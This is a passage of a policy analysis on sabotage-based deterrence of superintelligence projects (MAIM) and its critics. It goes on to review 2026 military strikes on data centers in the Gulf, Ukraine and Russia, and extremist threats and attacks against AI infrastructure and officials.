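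Inspections would help with all of this, but MIRI found the argument for them circular. A state needs inspections to know when its threat applies, yet under the proposal it would use that threat to obtain them. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that deterrence can start with ordinary espionage and develop into verification as both sides see the benefit. This resolves the circularity only if espionage alone is good enough at the start to show a state when its threat applies.

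### Does sabotage only cause delay?

MIRI also argued that a state could rarely stop a project for good. If someone corrupts a training run, the developer can return to an earlier checkpoint. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of those within its reach. In the war games MIRI describes, the American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's AI projects, but both kept advancing, only more slowly. Even missile strikes had not halted AI development in any game MIRI's essayist had seen, though he acknowledged that the sample was small.

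Physical damage could delay a developer longer than a corrupted training run would, because large transformers take a long time to replace. But the developer could continue at another campus if it had one.

The RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that a state loses its project whether it gives it up in response to a threat or carries on and is attacked. This gives the state a reason to carry on and hope no attack comes, but the losses are not quite equal. A government that stops a training run still has the data center and can use it for ordinary services, whereas a government that waits to be attacked may lose the building too.

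Hendrycks and Khoja also argued that a state determined to race would have to spend heavily on protection, which would leave less for research. Its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions and give others grounds for stronger measures. They added that MAIM only had to hold for some years, until states could agree on something more stable, so it could succeed by delaying superintelligence rather than preventing it forever.

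Dispersed computing is a more serious problem for MAIM because it could leave an attacker without a decisive target. Wildeford and Delaney thought developers might spread training over many places or hide it underground, and Arnold added that at least a dozen US labs were working on frontier models, some at several sites. A commenter defending the paper under Wildeford and Delaney's essay suggested that states that valued stability might agree to keep their computing concentrated.

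Data center construction has so far supported the argument made by Hendrycks and his coauthors, since the largest sites keep growing. But developers build large sites because they make training easiest when data centers are not under attack. A government that took the threat seriously might accept slower training so that it could spread the work across more sites.

### Whether anyone would believe the threat

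Wildeford and Delaney compared MAIM with nuclear deterrence on seven points. They judged that MAIM clearly lacked four strengths of nuclear deterrence: an obvious red line, visible attacks, certainty about who was responsible, and a shared understanding of the rules. They had doubts about the other three: whether a state could still retaliate after an attack, whether its retaliation would work, and whether anyone could lose control of the technology.

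Hendrycks and Khoja objected that this applied the wrong test. Under MAIM, states threaten to interfere with a rival's project before it is finished, as the United States tried to do with Iran's nuclear program, rather than to retaliate afterward, as in nuclear deterrence. Interference can work even when nobody knows who did it.

The 2025 proposal is right about the immediate damage an anonymous attack can do. But it also says that early, limited attacks can warn a rival that it has gone too far, and an anonymous attack does this badly. If a cooling system fails and the owner suspects a faulty pump, the owner hasn't been warned. If the owner suspects sabotage but blames the wrong country, the result is worse than if no warning had been sent.

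The other difficulty is that the victim can make threats too. A 2018 US nuclear policy review suggested that the country might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney conclude that China might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja cite similar statements by American generals as proof that ambiguous threats work. But if such threats work, they would also deter some of the cyberattacks that MAIM relies on.

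In 2025 governments regarded training an AI model as normal business and missile attacks on civilian data centers as far outside acceptable conduct. The Gulf strikes of 2026 have since tested the norm against such attacks. Hendrycks and Khoja expected attitudes to change as officials came to understand superintelligence, and pointed out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930.

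### Strong enough for terrorists, weak enough for states

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, which Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher wrote for MIRI in May 2025, describes four possible futures. In one, called Threat of Sabotage, AI progress stays slow because countries interfere with each other's projects or fear that others will interfere with theirs.

Whether deterrence lasts depends on how well states can see each other's progress, how easily they can sabotage it, and how long a country needs to advance secretly beyond the level that others will accept, which Barnett and Scher call breakout time. Rivals have to detect and stop the work within that time. If detection takes four months and preparing the sabotage takes two, a country that can break out in five months will succeed.

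States could improve these odds through agreements. They could allow more monitoring of each other, as the Open Skies treaty did with reconnaissance flights. They could lengthen breakout times by dismantling data centers or chip factories, much as naval powers scrapped warships under a 1922 treaty. They could also ban data centers in bunkers and submarines. Barnett and Scher propose research into what an acceptable version of "putting bombs under each other's data centers" would look like. They observe that with enough of these measures, the arrangement starts to resemble the negotiated halt they prefer.

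Under the proposal, security must be strong enough to keep models away from terrorists and criminals, but weak enough for rival governments to monitor AI projects and, if necessary, sabotage them. Even if developers find that level, it may not last. The victim learns something about its defenses from each attack, so a government might eventually run out of ways to attack.

A suitable middle level of protection against model theft is at least conceivable, since RAND's scale includes levels that should stop professional criminals but not the strongest states. Such a level is harder to find for physical sabotage. A wall around the transformers protects them from rifles but makes little difference to a missile, so a site can easily be safe from small groups and still vulnerable to armed forces. But a government's covert team can look very much like an organized group, and guards who stop one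 will often stop the other. Ordinary protection against terrorists therefore removes some of the more covert options from the escalation ladder and leaves the most overt, such as a missile strike.

Barnett and Scher rated the risks of each future as follows.

| Future | Loss of control of AI | Misuse | War | Lasting harmful regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
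| US national project to win the race | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation, as in 2025 | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The people making these judgments already favored a halt, but they rate sabotage as safer than a US national project on two counts and no worse on the others. The main remaining dangers of sabotage are war and the possibility that countries at peace with each other would still rush to build unsafe AI for profit.

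### When only missiles are left

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) consider deterrence as an alternative to a race for artificial general intelligence (AGI). They use the term to mean AI that is at least as good as the most competent people at every kind of mental work.

They begin with the usual case for racing. Suppose two states get 3 points each if both hold back and 2 each if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each state does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual restraint to a race between them.

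Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum change two of these numbers. They lower the payoff when both states race from 2 to 1, because haste increases the risk of catastrophe. They also lower the lone racer's payoff from 4 to 3, because a lead may not bring domination. A state that races alone now does no better than it would if both held back. But a state that expects its rival to race still does better by racing, since it gets 1 instead of 0. Restraint therefore depends on each state's confidence that the other will hold back, and threatening sabotage is one way to create that confidence.

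They worry that the milder threats may stop working. As AI projects become more valuable, governments and companies will protect them better, perhaps using AI to find and fix software flaws. Better surveillance will make covert sabotage harder. Serious, well-aimed damage from cyberattacks has been rare even in wars between capable states. If hacking and covert sabotage both fail, missiles are the only threat left. The danger would arise even if only one frightened country had no other way to stop a rival.

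A mistake could start a war. If a government hides its most advanced AI work, a rival could wrongly conclude that the work is happening in a particular data center and fire missiles at it, risking a nuclear response. Deterrence also requires everyone who matters to understand the threat, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a saying from nuclear history that there is always someone who "doesn't get the word."

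Other critics feared premature attacks. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that the danger comes from the race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. This is partly fair, since frightened governments might attack without having read the paper. But advice to prepare sabotage and keep data centers vulnerable could make attacks easier, and therefore more likely.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not claim to know whether deterrence or racing carries more risk of nuclear war. They think sabotage could slow progress for a while, until better algorithms and chips made the largest data centers unnecessary. The delay would leave more time for safety research, but states might also use that time to train AI systems to overpower their rivals. They prefer international agreements that states can verify and enforce.

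### How likely it is, and how it looks from China

Delaney later tried to quantify the prediction. He gave a 70 percent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to disempower it. If so, he gave a 60 percent chance that Chinese sabotage would delay US development by at least six months, and if that happened, a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about 25 percent. The result is sensitive to small changes in the estimates. Raising each by ten percentage points gives 39 percent, and lowering each by ten gives 15 percent.

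The first estimate depends on what Chinese leaders believe, which Western writers mostly have to infer. Delaney thinks influential people in China are more skeptical than their American counterparts that today's kind of language model will lead to superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite research that found no evidence in China's public statements or investment that it was racing to AGI. If both are right, Beijing might see little reason to attack an American training campus, and might also notice the danger late.

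MIRI was less relaxed, arguing that China clearly intends to match or exceed the United States in science and technology, and that neither country would accept second place. Delaney notes that Russia may have a stronger motive for sabotage than China because Russia has little hope of competing in AI.

### Resilience as an alternative

As a remedy, MIRI proposed drawing the red line much earlier, at advanced chip factories or large concentrations of computing power. These are easier to detect than automated research, but the rule would also delay many harmless uses of AI.

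Two of the RAND critics of 2025 proposed alternatives to threatening sabotage. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurances and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States deter conflict over AI by making its AI industry better able to withstand disruption.

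Under MAIM, data center owners should leave a training campus vulnerable to a determined state, whereas a policy of resilience would encourage them to keep spare equipment and be able to do the work at more than one site. Hendrycks and colleagues would worry that a rival might mistake such preparations for a bid to race ahead, and that worry is reasonable for a bunker that protects a training campus. Spare transformers for an inference fleet should alarm a rival much less, since they keep existing services running and do little to speed up the next model.

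## Strikes on data centers in the wars of 2026

In March 2026, a year after Hendrycks and his coauthors published their proposal, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centers in the Gulf. Iran was retaliating for a US and Israeli military campaign, not trying to stop anyone from building superintelligence. The sites ran everyday cloud services for banks and other businesses.

Armies had attacked data centers before 2026. *The environmental risks from attacks on data centres* (2026), by CEOBS, a group that studies the environmental effects of war, cites a Microsoft report that Ukrainian government data centers were among Russia's first cruise missile targets in 2022. Such attacks became frequent only in 2026, and most of the known victims were companies.

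### Iran's strikes on Amazon

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, said that drones had struck two of its buildings in the United Arab Emirates and that a nearby drone strike had damaged one in Bahrain. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) quotes the company's account of the damage, which included broken structures, interrupted power and, in some places, water damage from firefighting.

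Emily Harding of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, described the damage early in the war as moderate, but reported in *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare* that the disruption was extensive and reached banks and consumer services. On March 11 a strike also hit a data center in Tehran linked to Bank Sepah. The center held salary data for Iran's army and Revolutionary Guards, and the strike disrupted their pay. The same day, an outlet affiliated with the Guards published a list of 29 American technology company sites that Iran planned to attack.

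In April the damage in Bahrain spread to a second group of AWS buildings, and the company's whole Bahrain operation went offline. By the end of the month AWS had stopped billing customers in both countries and had warned that repairs would take several months.

In July the Revolutionary Guards claimed that they had destroyed Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain with several cruise missiles, in retaliation for a US strike on an unfinished nuclear power plant. TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) found no independent evidence for the attack and reported that neither Amazon nor American or Bahraini officials had confirmed it. The AWS status page listed Bahrain as unavailable, but it had done so for months.

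On September 15 AWS announced that it could not recover any data that customers had stored only in Bahrain, or only in one of its three groups of buildings in the UAE. Most customers had already moved elsewhere, using backups or copying what they could still reach. AWS has not said how many customers lost data or how much. It expects to give its next update on Bahrain in early 2027.

### Why nearby copies did not save the data

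AWS divides each of its regions into availability zones. A zone is one or more data centers with their own power and network links, far enough from the other zones that a fire or flood should affect only one zone. The zones also have to be fairly close together, because many customers want every change to their data copied to a second zone before they treat it as final. A signal in optical fiber travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a round trip between zones 50 kilometers apart takes half a millisecond, which is easily short enough for a bank's database. A round trip to a region 5,000 kilometers away takes at least 50 milliseconds, and waiting that long for every change would slow the database badly.

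This arrangement works well as long as zones fail independently. Suppose unrelated accidents give each of three zones a 1 percent chance of being destroyed in a given year. The chance of losing all three is then one in a million. Now suppose the only danger is a war, which has a 1 percent chance of happening that year and would give each zone a 50 percent chance of being destroyed. Each zone's risk falls to half a percent, but the chance of losing all three rises to one in 800.

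In Bahrain the damage affected more than one zone and, according to AWS, "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand." CircleID's *AWS Says Iran Strikes Caused Permanent Customer Data Loss* concludes that customers who need protection against such damage must keep a copy of their data outside the region. The UAE case is less clear because the confirmed permanent loss there covers only data that existed in a single zone. AWS is still working on the other two zones, so customers who used several may yet get their data back.

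A distant copy is useful even if it is slightly out of date. A company that sends a copy of its data abroad every night would lose at most a day of changes, and the same applies to an AI developer's checkpoints.

### Russia's strikes on Kyiv

Russia started hitting Ukrainian data centers and internet providers more often in mid-September. NV's *Russia intensifies strikes on Ukraine’s digital infrastructure* (2026) describes three consecutive days of damage in Kyiv. On September 23, strikes damaged data centers housing equipment for two internet providers, and about 100,000 households had trouble getting online. Another provider said a strike had hit a major internet exchange, where networks pass traffic to one another. Overnight into September 24, strikes destroyed a data center used by the hosting company MiroHost and damaged equipment at another host.

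The next day a drone hit a business center that housed a data center belonging to Datagroup, a telecommunications company. The strike killed four people and injured seven, according to TechSpot's *Russia targets Ukraine's data centers as attacks disrupt internet access* (2026). Datagroup said its customers' data was safe and its services were running from backup sites. Cosmonova, which lost a data center on September 25 or 26, also said it had preserved customer data because it kept backups in several places. But it had to shut the damaged site, which interrupted several television channels, according to Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a ‘mandatory digital detox’* (2026).

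Ukraine's foreign minister said the strikes had also disrupted access to air raid warnings on mobile phones. This disruption was probably the most dangerous effect for people in Kyiv.

Even so, nobody in Ukraine reported permanent losses like those in the Gulf. Companies had spent more than four years preparing for Russian attacks, and Ukraine already kept critical data on servers in allied countries. After the September strikes, some companies moved more data abroad.

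### Ukraine's strikes on Yandex

Ukraine retaliated in October. Its main target was Yandex, which provides much of Russia's web search, maps, taxis, email and cloud computing. According to *'This effectively sets Russia far behind in the AI race'* (2026), an Associated Press report published by Fortune, drones hit Yandex data centers in Sasovo on October 8, Kaluga on October 9 and Vladimir on October 11. They hit a Sberbank data center on October 14 and one serving the social network VKontakte on October 18.

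Yandex confirmed serious damage, saying that its Sasovo data center had stopped working completely, part of its Kaluga data center was out of service, and neither attack had hurt any employees (Rossiyskaya Gazeta, *Что происходит с дата-центрами «Яндекса» после атак БПЛА. Официальный комментарий компании*, 2026). The Vladimir data center shut down after the third strike. Across Russia, people had trouble with banking, online shopping, navigation, ride-hailing and AI chatbots, and some commercial courts reportedly postponed hearings.

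Yandex had held drills for losing one of its six data centers, but not for losing three in four days. Suppose the six were the same size and each ran at 80 percent of capacity. After losing one, the other five could do all the work at 96 percent. After losing three, the other three would need to run at 160 percent, so some services would have to stop. Grid planners face the same problem when they prepare for the loss of one substation and an attacker disables several.

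On October 11, the day of the Vladimir strike, Yandex said it was restoring its best-known services (search, maps, taxis and mail), though some functions remained unavailable. Xinhua's *Russian IT giant Yandex resuming services following Ukrainian drone attacks* (2026) adds that users of Yandex's payment service still couldn't reach their money and had no date for regaining access.

Recovering stored data took longer. By November 10 Yandex had restored 97.16 percent of its cloud customers' data, according to Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026). Yandex said it could not recover the remaining 2.84 percent because the equipment was too badly damaged and those customers had no backups on its platform. On December 2 Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» рассказал, как проходило восстановление после атак ВСУ на ЦОДы* (2026) reported that Yandex had restored access to 99.99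 percent of the files in Disk, its file storage service.

These figures cover data, and replacing the hardware may take longer. The Insider's *Replacing equipment at Yandex data centers damaged by Ukrainian drones* (2026) reports that an industry source told the newspaper Kommersant deliveries could take up to six months. A six-month wait would last until April 2027. Most experts the Associated Press consulted expected repairs to take months, if not years.

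### How many attacks, and on whose word

By October 17, 2026, there had been at least 27 attacks on data centers, according to a conservative estimate that CEOBS attributes to NBC News. CEOBS doesn't explain how the attacks were counted, so it's unclear whether two buildings hit in one night count as one attack or two, or whether the estimate includes attacks that only the attacker reported. The estimate covers attacks only up to the day before the strike on VKontakte's data center, and CEOBS says more attacks followed.

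The strongest evidence comes from AWS, Datagroup, Cosmonova and Yandex, which all admitted damage despite having good reason to play it down. Photographs also show the damaged office building in Kyiv, and CEOBS has collected satellite images and photographs from other sites.

Attackers' claims have a mixed record. Xinhua's *Ukraine says it struck Russian data center, military-linked facilities* (2026) quotes Fire Point, a Ukrainian drone maker, as saying that its drones had disabled several modules of the Kaluga site. Fire Point has an interest in making such a claim, but Yandex gave nearly the same account of the damage in Meduza's *Several modules of Yandex’s data center in Russia completely knocked out* (2026). Iran's claim about the July missiles is still unconfirmed. Russia's defense ministry said it had hit sites belonging to at least four other Ukrainian operators in September, and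 the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *Russian Forces Hit Data Centers Used by Ukraine's Military* (2026) reports that the ministry claimed more strikes in October. Some of the ministry's claims are probably true, since Russia was plainly attacking such sites, but they aren't enough on their own to establish what it damaged.

### Effective targets or temporary trouble?

The historian Phillips O'Brien (2026) argues in *Targeting Data Centers As An Effective Tool Of War* that data centers have proved to be effective targets. He says the Yandex strikes had immediate strategic effects, including on information warfare, and show where war is heading. He also expects attacks on data centers in conflicts short of war. An attempted arson at a data center in Lithuania that October, which the prime minister blamed on Russia, may be an early example.

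He also treats Russia's dismissal of the damage as a sign of how worried Moscow is. That is weak evidence, because Russia would presumably also dismiss the damage if it were minor.

Yandex began restoring its main services within days and eventually recovered nearly all the data. Ukraine has thousands of internet providers, so Ukrainian experts doubt that Russia could shut down the whole network. The Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, saw the Russian campaign mainly as an attempt to weaken Ukraine's economy after failures on the battlefield, and expected repairs to raise customers' bills.

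Both views have some truth. A strike can do a lot of harm in a few days, particularly where one company runs many services from a few large sites, and the hardware stays broken long after the services return. Military gains are much harder to find. Zelensky suggested that the Yandex strikes had reduced bot activity on social media, but others soon disputed this. Ukrainian officials found no sign that the September strikes had damaged military communications. Even the clearest effect on an army, the disruption of soldiers' pay in Iran, would not by itself stop a war.

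### Air defense

Axios' *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era* (2026) reports that the Gulf sites had protection against intruders but not against drones or missiles. A data center is large and easy to find, and even a drone carrying a fairly small load of explosives can do lasting damage. Fences, guards and entry checks, which make up most of the physical measures in RAND's security levels, don't help against such an attack.

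Governments struggled to protect data centers. On September 25 Zelensky said that Ukraine had approved extra measures to protect data centers and other communications sites, and that senior officials would be personally responsible for carrying them out. He did not say what the measures were. Ukraine was already short of interceptors for the American Patriot system because the war with Iran had depleted the stockpiles. Nobody has explained why Russian air defenses near the Yandex sites failed. Nick Reiners of the consultancy Eurasia Group said Russia had too little air defense for such a big country.

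Harding wants the US government to declare that it will treat an attack on critical American companies' assets as an attack on the United States. She also wants it to share intelligence sooner and to consider acting as a backup insurer. The intelligence and insurance proposals seem useful. The declaration might deter a country at peace with the United States, but Iran hit the AWS sites when American forces were already bombing it, so a threat of retaliation would have changed little.

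Air defense makes more sense for a few very valuable sites than for hundreds of ordinary ones. A country could perhaps afford dedicated interceptors for a gigawatt training campus, but not for every building in an inference fleet. For a fleet, spare capacity in other countries is probably a better use of the money.

### Investment in the Gulf

The attacks came while Gulf states were trying to become a major center for AI. Their most ambitious project was Stargate UAE, a planned one-gigawatt data center in Abu Dhabi backed by OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia and others at a cost of about $30 billion. In April, Iran threatened to annihilate it. By September the Emirati plan was reportedly under review, according to Connor Martin in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. Martin adds that war insurance in the region has become more expensive,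 and that AWS, Microsoft, Oracle and Google cannot promise customers that there won't be more attacks.

In October Iran's security chief warned that data centers and undersea cables would be targets if the fighting resumed. AWS still says it will replace the damaged equipment and stay in both countries. In Russia, Yandex shares fell only about 4 percent after the second strike, before the company lost its third site. Customers may bear the longer-term cost, because the industry expects higher prices for servers and cloud services.

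A developer choosing where to put a training campus now has to consider which countries could reach it with drones, as well as where it can get power. But a review of one project does not mean that developers are generally pulling out of the Gulf.

### Cloud sites, not training campuses

The data centers hit in 2026 mostly provided cloud and internet services, and none was a frontier training campus. Fire Point described Kaluga as Yandex's largest data center, with a design capacity of 63 MW. Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site has about sixteen times that capacity, even counting only its computing hardware.

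Some of the Russian sites ran AI. Sasovo housed two of Yandex's three supercomputers, and two of the sites did both cloud and AI work. The supercomputers use Nvidia A100 chips, a 2020 model that Russia can't easily replace under export controls. Mikhail Klimarev, a Russian internet activist, said the attacks had set Russia far behind in the AI race. But Martin expects almost no effect on the global race, because Russia was already well behind the United States and China. A Kremlin-aligned university put the gap at as much as three to five years. The Sberbank data center was still under construction, so it probably had less computing to lose.

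The strikes therefore offer better evidence about inference fleets than about training. They show what happens to users when several sites go down together, and how much depends on having copies far away. No developer has yet had to restart a frontier training run after a missile strike, and nobody knows how quickly one could find enough chips elsewhere. A drone that disables a small data center might damage only one hall of a large training campus, but a strike on equipment that the whole campus shares could stop far more work. Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare* describes the largest AI campuses, with their own dedicated power lines, as a new class of strategic targets, which is plausible but untested.

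The strikes also provide little evidence about whether a state would attack a data center to stop a rival's AI project, as MAIM predicts, because Iran, Russia and Ukraine were already at war. The strikes have made it harder to argue that bombing a civilian data center is unthinkable, but attacking one in peacetime would still be a much bigger step.

### Are data centers lawful targets?

Iran and Russia both gave reasons for treating data centers as military targets. The Iranian outlet called its 29 targets "legitimate" because of the companies' supposed links to Israel. Russia's defense ministry said Datagroup's site processed and transmitted intelligence for Ukraine's armed forces.

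The usual test for whether a building is a lawful target comes from Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. The building must contribute effectively to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying it must offer a definite military advantage at the time. Even then, an attack is unlawful if the attacker expects it to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage.

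If Datagroup was handling military intelligence, its data center could have been a lawful target even though it also served civilians. Oleksandr Fedienko, who heads a Ukrainian parliamentary subcommittee on cybersecurity, said there was no evidence of damage to military or government networks. This suggests that Russia gained little, though it doesn't settle what was on the servers. A small gain makes the four deaths and the household outages harder to justify.

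Iran's argument is weaker, because a company's links to Israel or the American military don't turn all of its buildings into military objects. Iran would have to show what the particular sites in the UAE and Bahrain were doing. Ukraine would also have difficulty justifying its strikes on Yandex's data centers if retaliation was its only reason, because the protocol forbids reprisals against civilian objects. The legality of those strikes depends on how far the data centers supported Russia's war. The United States accepts attacks on some industries that sustain an enemy's war effort, but most other countries take a narrower view of which economic targets are lawful.

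Harding doubts that Iran or Russia would care about such limits. She is probably right about those two governments, but the rules still affect which attacks other states will condemn or copy.

The test could apply to frontier AI sites too. If an army uses a model to plan operations, the data centers running it may become lawful targets, along with the civilian services on the same machines. A training campus is a less obvious case, but "purpose" in the protocol includes intended future use, so an attacker could argue that a campus developing a model for the military already qualifies. Operators could reduce the risk to civilians by keeping military work at separate sites, but this would make it easier for an enemy to choose which sites to attack.

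## Attacks by extremists and state proxies outside war zones

Armed forces carried out the 2026 strikes in the Gulf, Ukraine and Russia. In countries at peace, the attackers have been individuals, small extremist groups and people whom officials suspect of working for Russia. They have done far less damage, but in the United States, which has the largest AI sites, they are a more immediate danger than missiles.

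### The 2021 plot in Virginia

In January 2021, before the current anger about AI, a 28-year-old Texan named Seth Pendley told a confidential source that he wanted to blow up an Amazon data center in Virginia. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Texas Man Sentenced to 10 Years for Plotting to Attack Data Centers*, he believed that the FBI and the CIA used Amazon's servers, and he hoped to "kill off about 70% of the internet." He expected the authorities to react so harshly that Americans would rise up against what he saw as a dictatorship.

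Pendley had a list of targets and a hand-drawn map, but no explosives. The source offered to help and introduced him to a supposed supplier who was an undercover FBI employee. On April 8 Pendley loaded fake bombs into his car, and agents arrested him. He pleaded guilty in June to attempting to destroy a building with an explosive, and a judge sentenced him to ten years in prison.

Investigators got close to Pendley early, as they did with the suspects in the Baltimore and Nashville substation plots, so the case provides little evidence of how well the site was protected. It's also unclear whether Pendley could have found explosives by himself. He was badly wrong about the internet, which doesn't depend on one company's building. But an attacker could fall far short of Pendley's goal and still cause serious trouble, as the accidental fault at an Amazon site in northern Virginia showed in 2025.

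### Indianapolis and San Francisco

On April 1, 2026, a city commission in Indianapolis voted 6 to 2 to rezone land for a $500 million data center. Ron Gibson, the district's councilman, was not on the commission but publicly supported the project. Five days later he found that someone had fired 13 rounds into his home and left a note reading "No Data Centers." Gibson said the bullets struck just steps from the table where his son had been playing the day before (Fortune, 2026).

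Prosecutors say that on April 10 a Texas man threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then walked to the company's headquarters and threatened to burn it down. Altman was unhurt. The Miami Herald's *Data Center Backlash Turns to Threats and Violence as Anger Spreads* (2026) reports that investigators found writings in which the suspect opposed AI and warned of "our impending extinction."

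In June the authorities charged five people with plotting to attack a martial arts event at the White House. One suspect's online group had complained about data centers using up local water, government corruption and the Jeffrey Epstein files. The alleged target had nothing to do with AI, so calling this an anti-AI plot would be an overstatement.

Much less prominent people have also received threats. The treasurer of Saline Township, Michigan, resigned in May, citing death threats over a data center for OpenAI and Oracle. Her board had voted against rezoning the land, and construction went ahead only after a settlement.

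None of these American cases involved damage to a data center. Yannick Veilleux-Lepage of the Royal Military College of Canada, who wrote *Beyond Misuse*, an April 2026 study of AI and political violence, told Newsweek that attackers turn to easier targets as executives hire bodyguards and companies secure their offices. Local officials have public addresses and no guards. The evidence for this shift is thin, though the idea is plausible, since the firebomb hit the home of the industry's best-known executive four days after the shooting in Indianapolis.

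The Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge* warns that better protection for data centers may divert attackers to the substations, power lines and contractors that serve them. An operator that spends its whole security budget on the computer halls could therefore shift attacks to equipment the data center needs just as much.

### Arson in France and Germany

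European anarchists have targeted AI sites more directly. Mauro Lubrano of the University of Bath studies anti-technology extremism, the belief that technology threatens humanity and must be eradicated. His *War Against Technology* (Lubrano, 2026) describes a November 2025 arson attack on the construction site of an AI campus at an Equinix data center in Meudon, France. The attackers accused Equinix of complicity in mass surveillance and the war in Gaza.

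In January 2026 an anarchist network called Vulkangruppe burned power cables in Berlin, cutting power to 45,000 homes and 2,000 businesses. The group said it was fighting the fossil fuel industry and the electricity demand of AI data centers. Lubrano attributes at least 13 attacks to the network since 2011, including one in 2024 that stopped production at Tesla's factory outside Berlin for several days.

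In 2025 anarchists set fire to power pylons near Berlin to hit a technology park in Adlershof, and tens of thousands of households lost power for days. The same year, arson at a substation and several pylons during the Cannes film festival affected about 160,000 homes. The attackers said they were also targeting technology factories in the area.

Cutting a shared power line is a poor way to stop a data center, because a site with backup generators may keep running while its neighbors lose power. A gigawatt training campus with its own substation and only partial backup is more exposed, and an attack there would do more harm to the intended target and less to households.

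### How much violence there is

Lubrano points out that researchers lack a comprehensive database of anti-technology attacks, and that existing databases often file such attacks under other causes, such as environmentalism. The Center for Strategic and International Studies catalogs attacks and disrupted plots in its *U.S. Terrorism Incidents Dataset* and acknowledges that classifying terrorism involves unavoidable judgment calls.

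Those judgments change which American cases from 2026 are counted. Counting every case in which suspects mentioned AI or data centers would include Indianapolis, San Francisco and the White House plot. Requiring AI to be the main motive would exclude the White House plot, and counting only physical damage to AI facilities would exclude all three. The Berlin attack is also hard to classify, because the attackers named AI among their reasons but damaged the public grid.

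In September 2025 the risk consultancy Stratfor described only "sporadic violent plots and a few low-level attacks" on AI infrastructure, and predicted that the calm would not last. The attacks in Meudon, Berlin, Indianapolis and San Francisco over the next seven months fit that prediction. But a handful of cases can't establish a rate, especially since several came within days of each other in April and may partly reflect imitation. Altman's alleged attacker had earlier talked of copying Luigi Mangione, who is accused of killing a health insurance executive.

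Online threats are far more common. The Soufan Center (2026), a research group that studies political violence, found that the threat it saw most often was sabotage of planned or working data centers. It identified hundreds of threatening posts, a small fraction of the wider discussion, according to the Counter Extremism Project.

Forecasts of anti-AI violence are mostly about its direction. Lubrano expects a steady run of sabotage and other minor attacks, with occasional attacks on prominent people. Veilleux-Lepage's study does not predict how often violence will occur. McCabe's *Will AI Concerns Become a New Source of Terrorism?* (CSIS, 2026) compares the record of anti-AI violence with how earlier terrorist causes emerged. History is probably a better guide than extrapolating from so few attacks, although most angry movements never produce a terrorist campaign.

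Data center operators are already reacting. Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* (2026) reports that the FBI has increased its contact with data center owners and that some sites have bought robot guard dogs. A security contractor described "an incredible uptick" in inquiries, though he has a commercial interest in saying so.

### Protest and extremism

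Lawful opposition to data centers is much more common than violence. Fortune (2026) reports that Data Center Watch, a research firm, counted 833 active opposition groups in 49 states at the end of March 2026, up from 396 three months earlier. At least 75 projects worth more than $130 billion were delayed or canceled in those three months. Nothing in the record suggests that violence has held up construction on a similar scale, so most opponents have little practical reason to turn to it.

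Some official warnings seem to blur the difference between criticism and terrorism. Gadget Review's *Why the FBI Now Sees “AI Criticism” as Domestic Terrorism* describes reports from fusion centers, the offices where American police forces and federal agencies share intelligence. Such reports named More Perfect Union, a nonprofit news organization, because it covered a Georgia data center's effect on its neighbors. Spencer Reynolds of the NAACP Legal Defense Fund sees the reports as part of a long history of agencies singling out protest.

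Companies may be making a similar mistake. In September, Krištopaitytė (2026) reported in *Anthropic is developing a surveillance system to track anti-AI activists* that Anthropic was building a system to monitor anti-AI activism. A company has good reason to look for threats against its staff, especially after the attack on Altman's home, but tracking activism in general is harder to justify.

Arrests can also be a misleading measure of the danger. *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026) describes residents whom police arrested at public meetings and officials who received threats. Both suggest rising tension, but an arrest at a meeting is not evidence of planned violence, so counting arrests and threats together would exaggerate the danger.

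The Counter Extremism Project proposes that analysts look for a specific target, scouting, the ability to carry out an attack and steps toward doing so, which is more useful than looking for hostility to AI. Pendley met most of these criteria with his list, his map and his attempt to buy explosives, while a group that fills a zoning hearing meets none.

Lubrano (2026), in *A Silent Escalation*, adds that treating critics as a security threat could lead to more violence by confirming what the most radical among them already believe, though this is difficult to prove. A simpler objection is that investigators would spend their time on 833 mostly peaceful groups and miss the next attacker, who may belong to no group.

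### Fires at Starlink stations

At about 2 a.m. on October 18, 2026, someone started a fire at a site in Vilnius that SpaceX rents for its satellite internet service, Starlink. *NKVC vadovas* (2026), from the Lithuanian news agency BNS, placed the fire on the grounds of a data center, but the target was satellite equipment rather than servers. Nine antennas there help provide internet access to Ukraine, as well as to local residents, businesses and the military.

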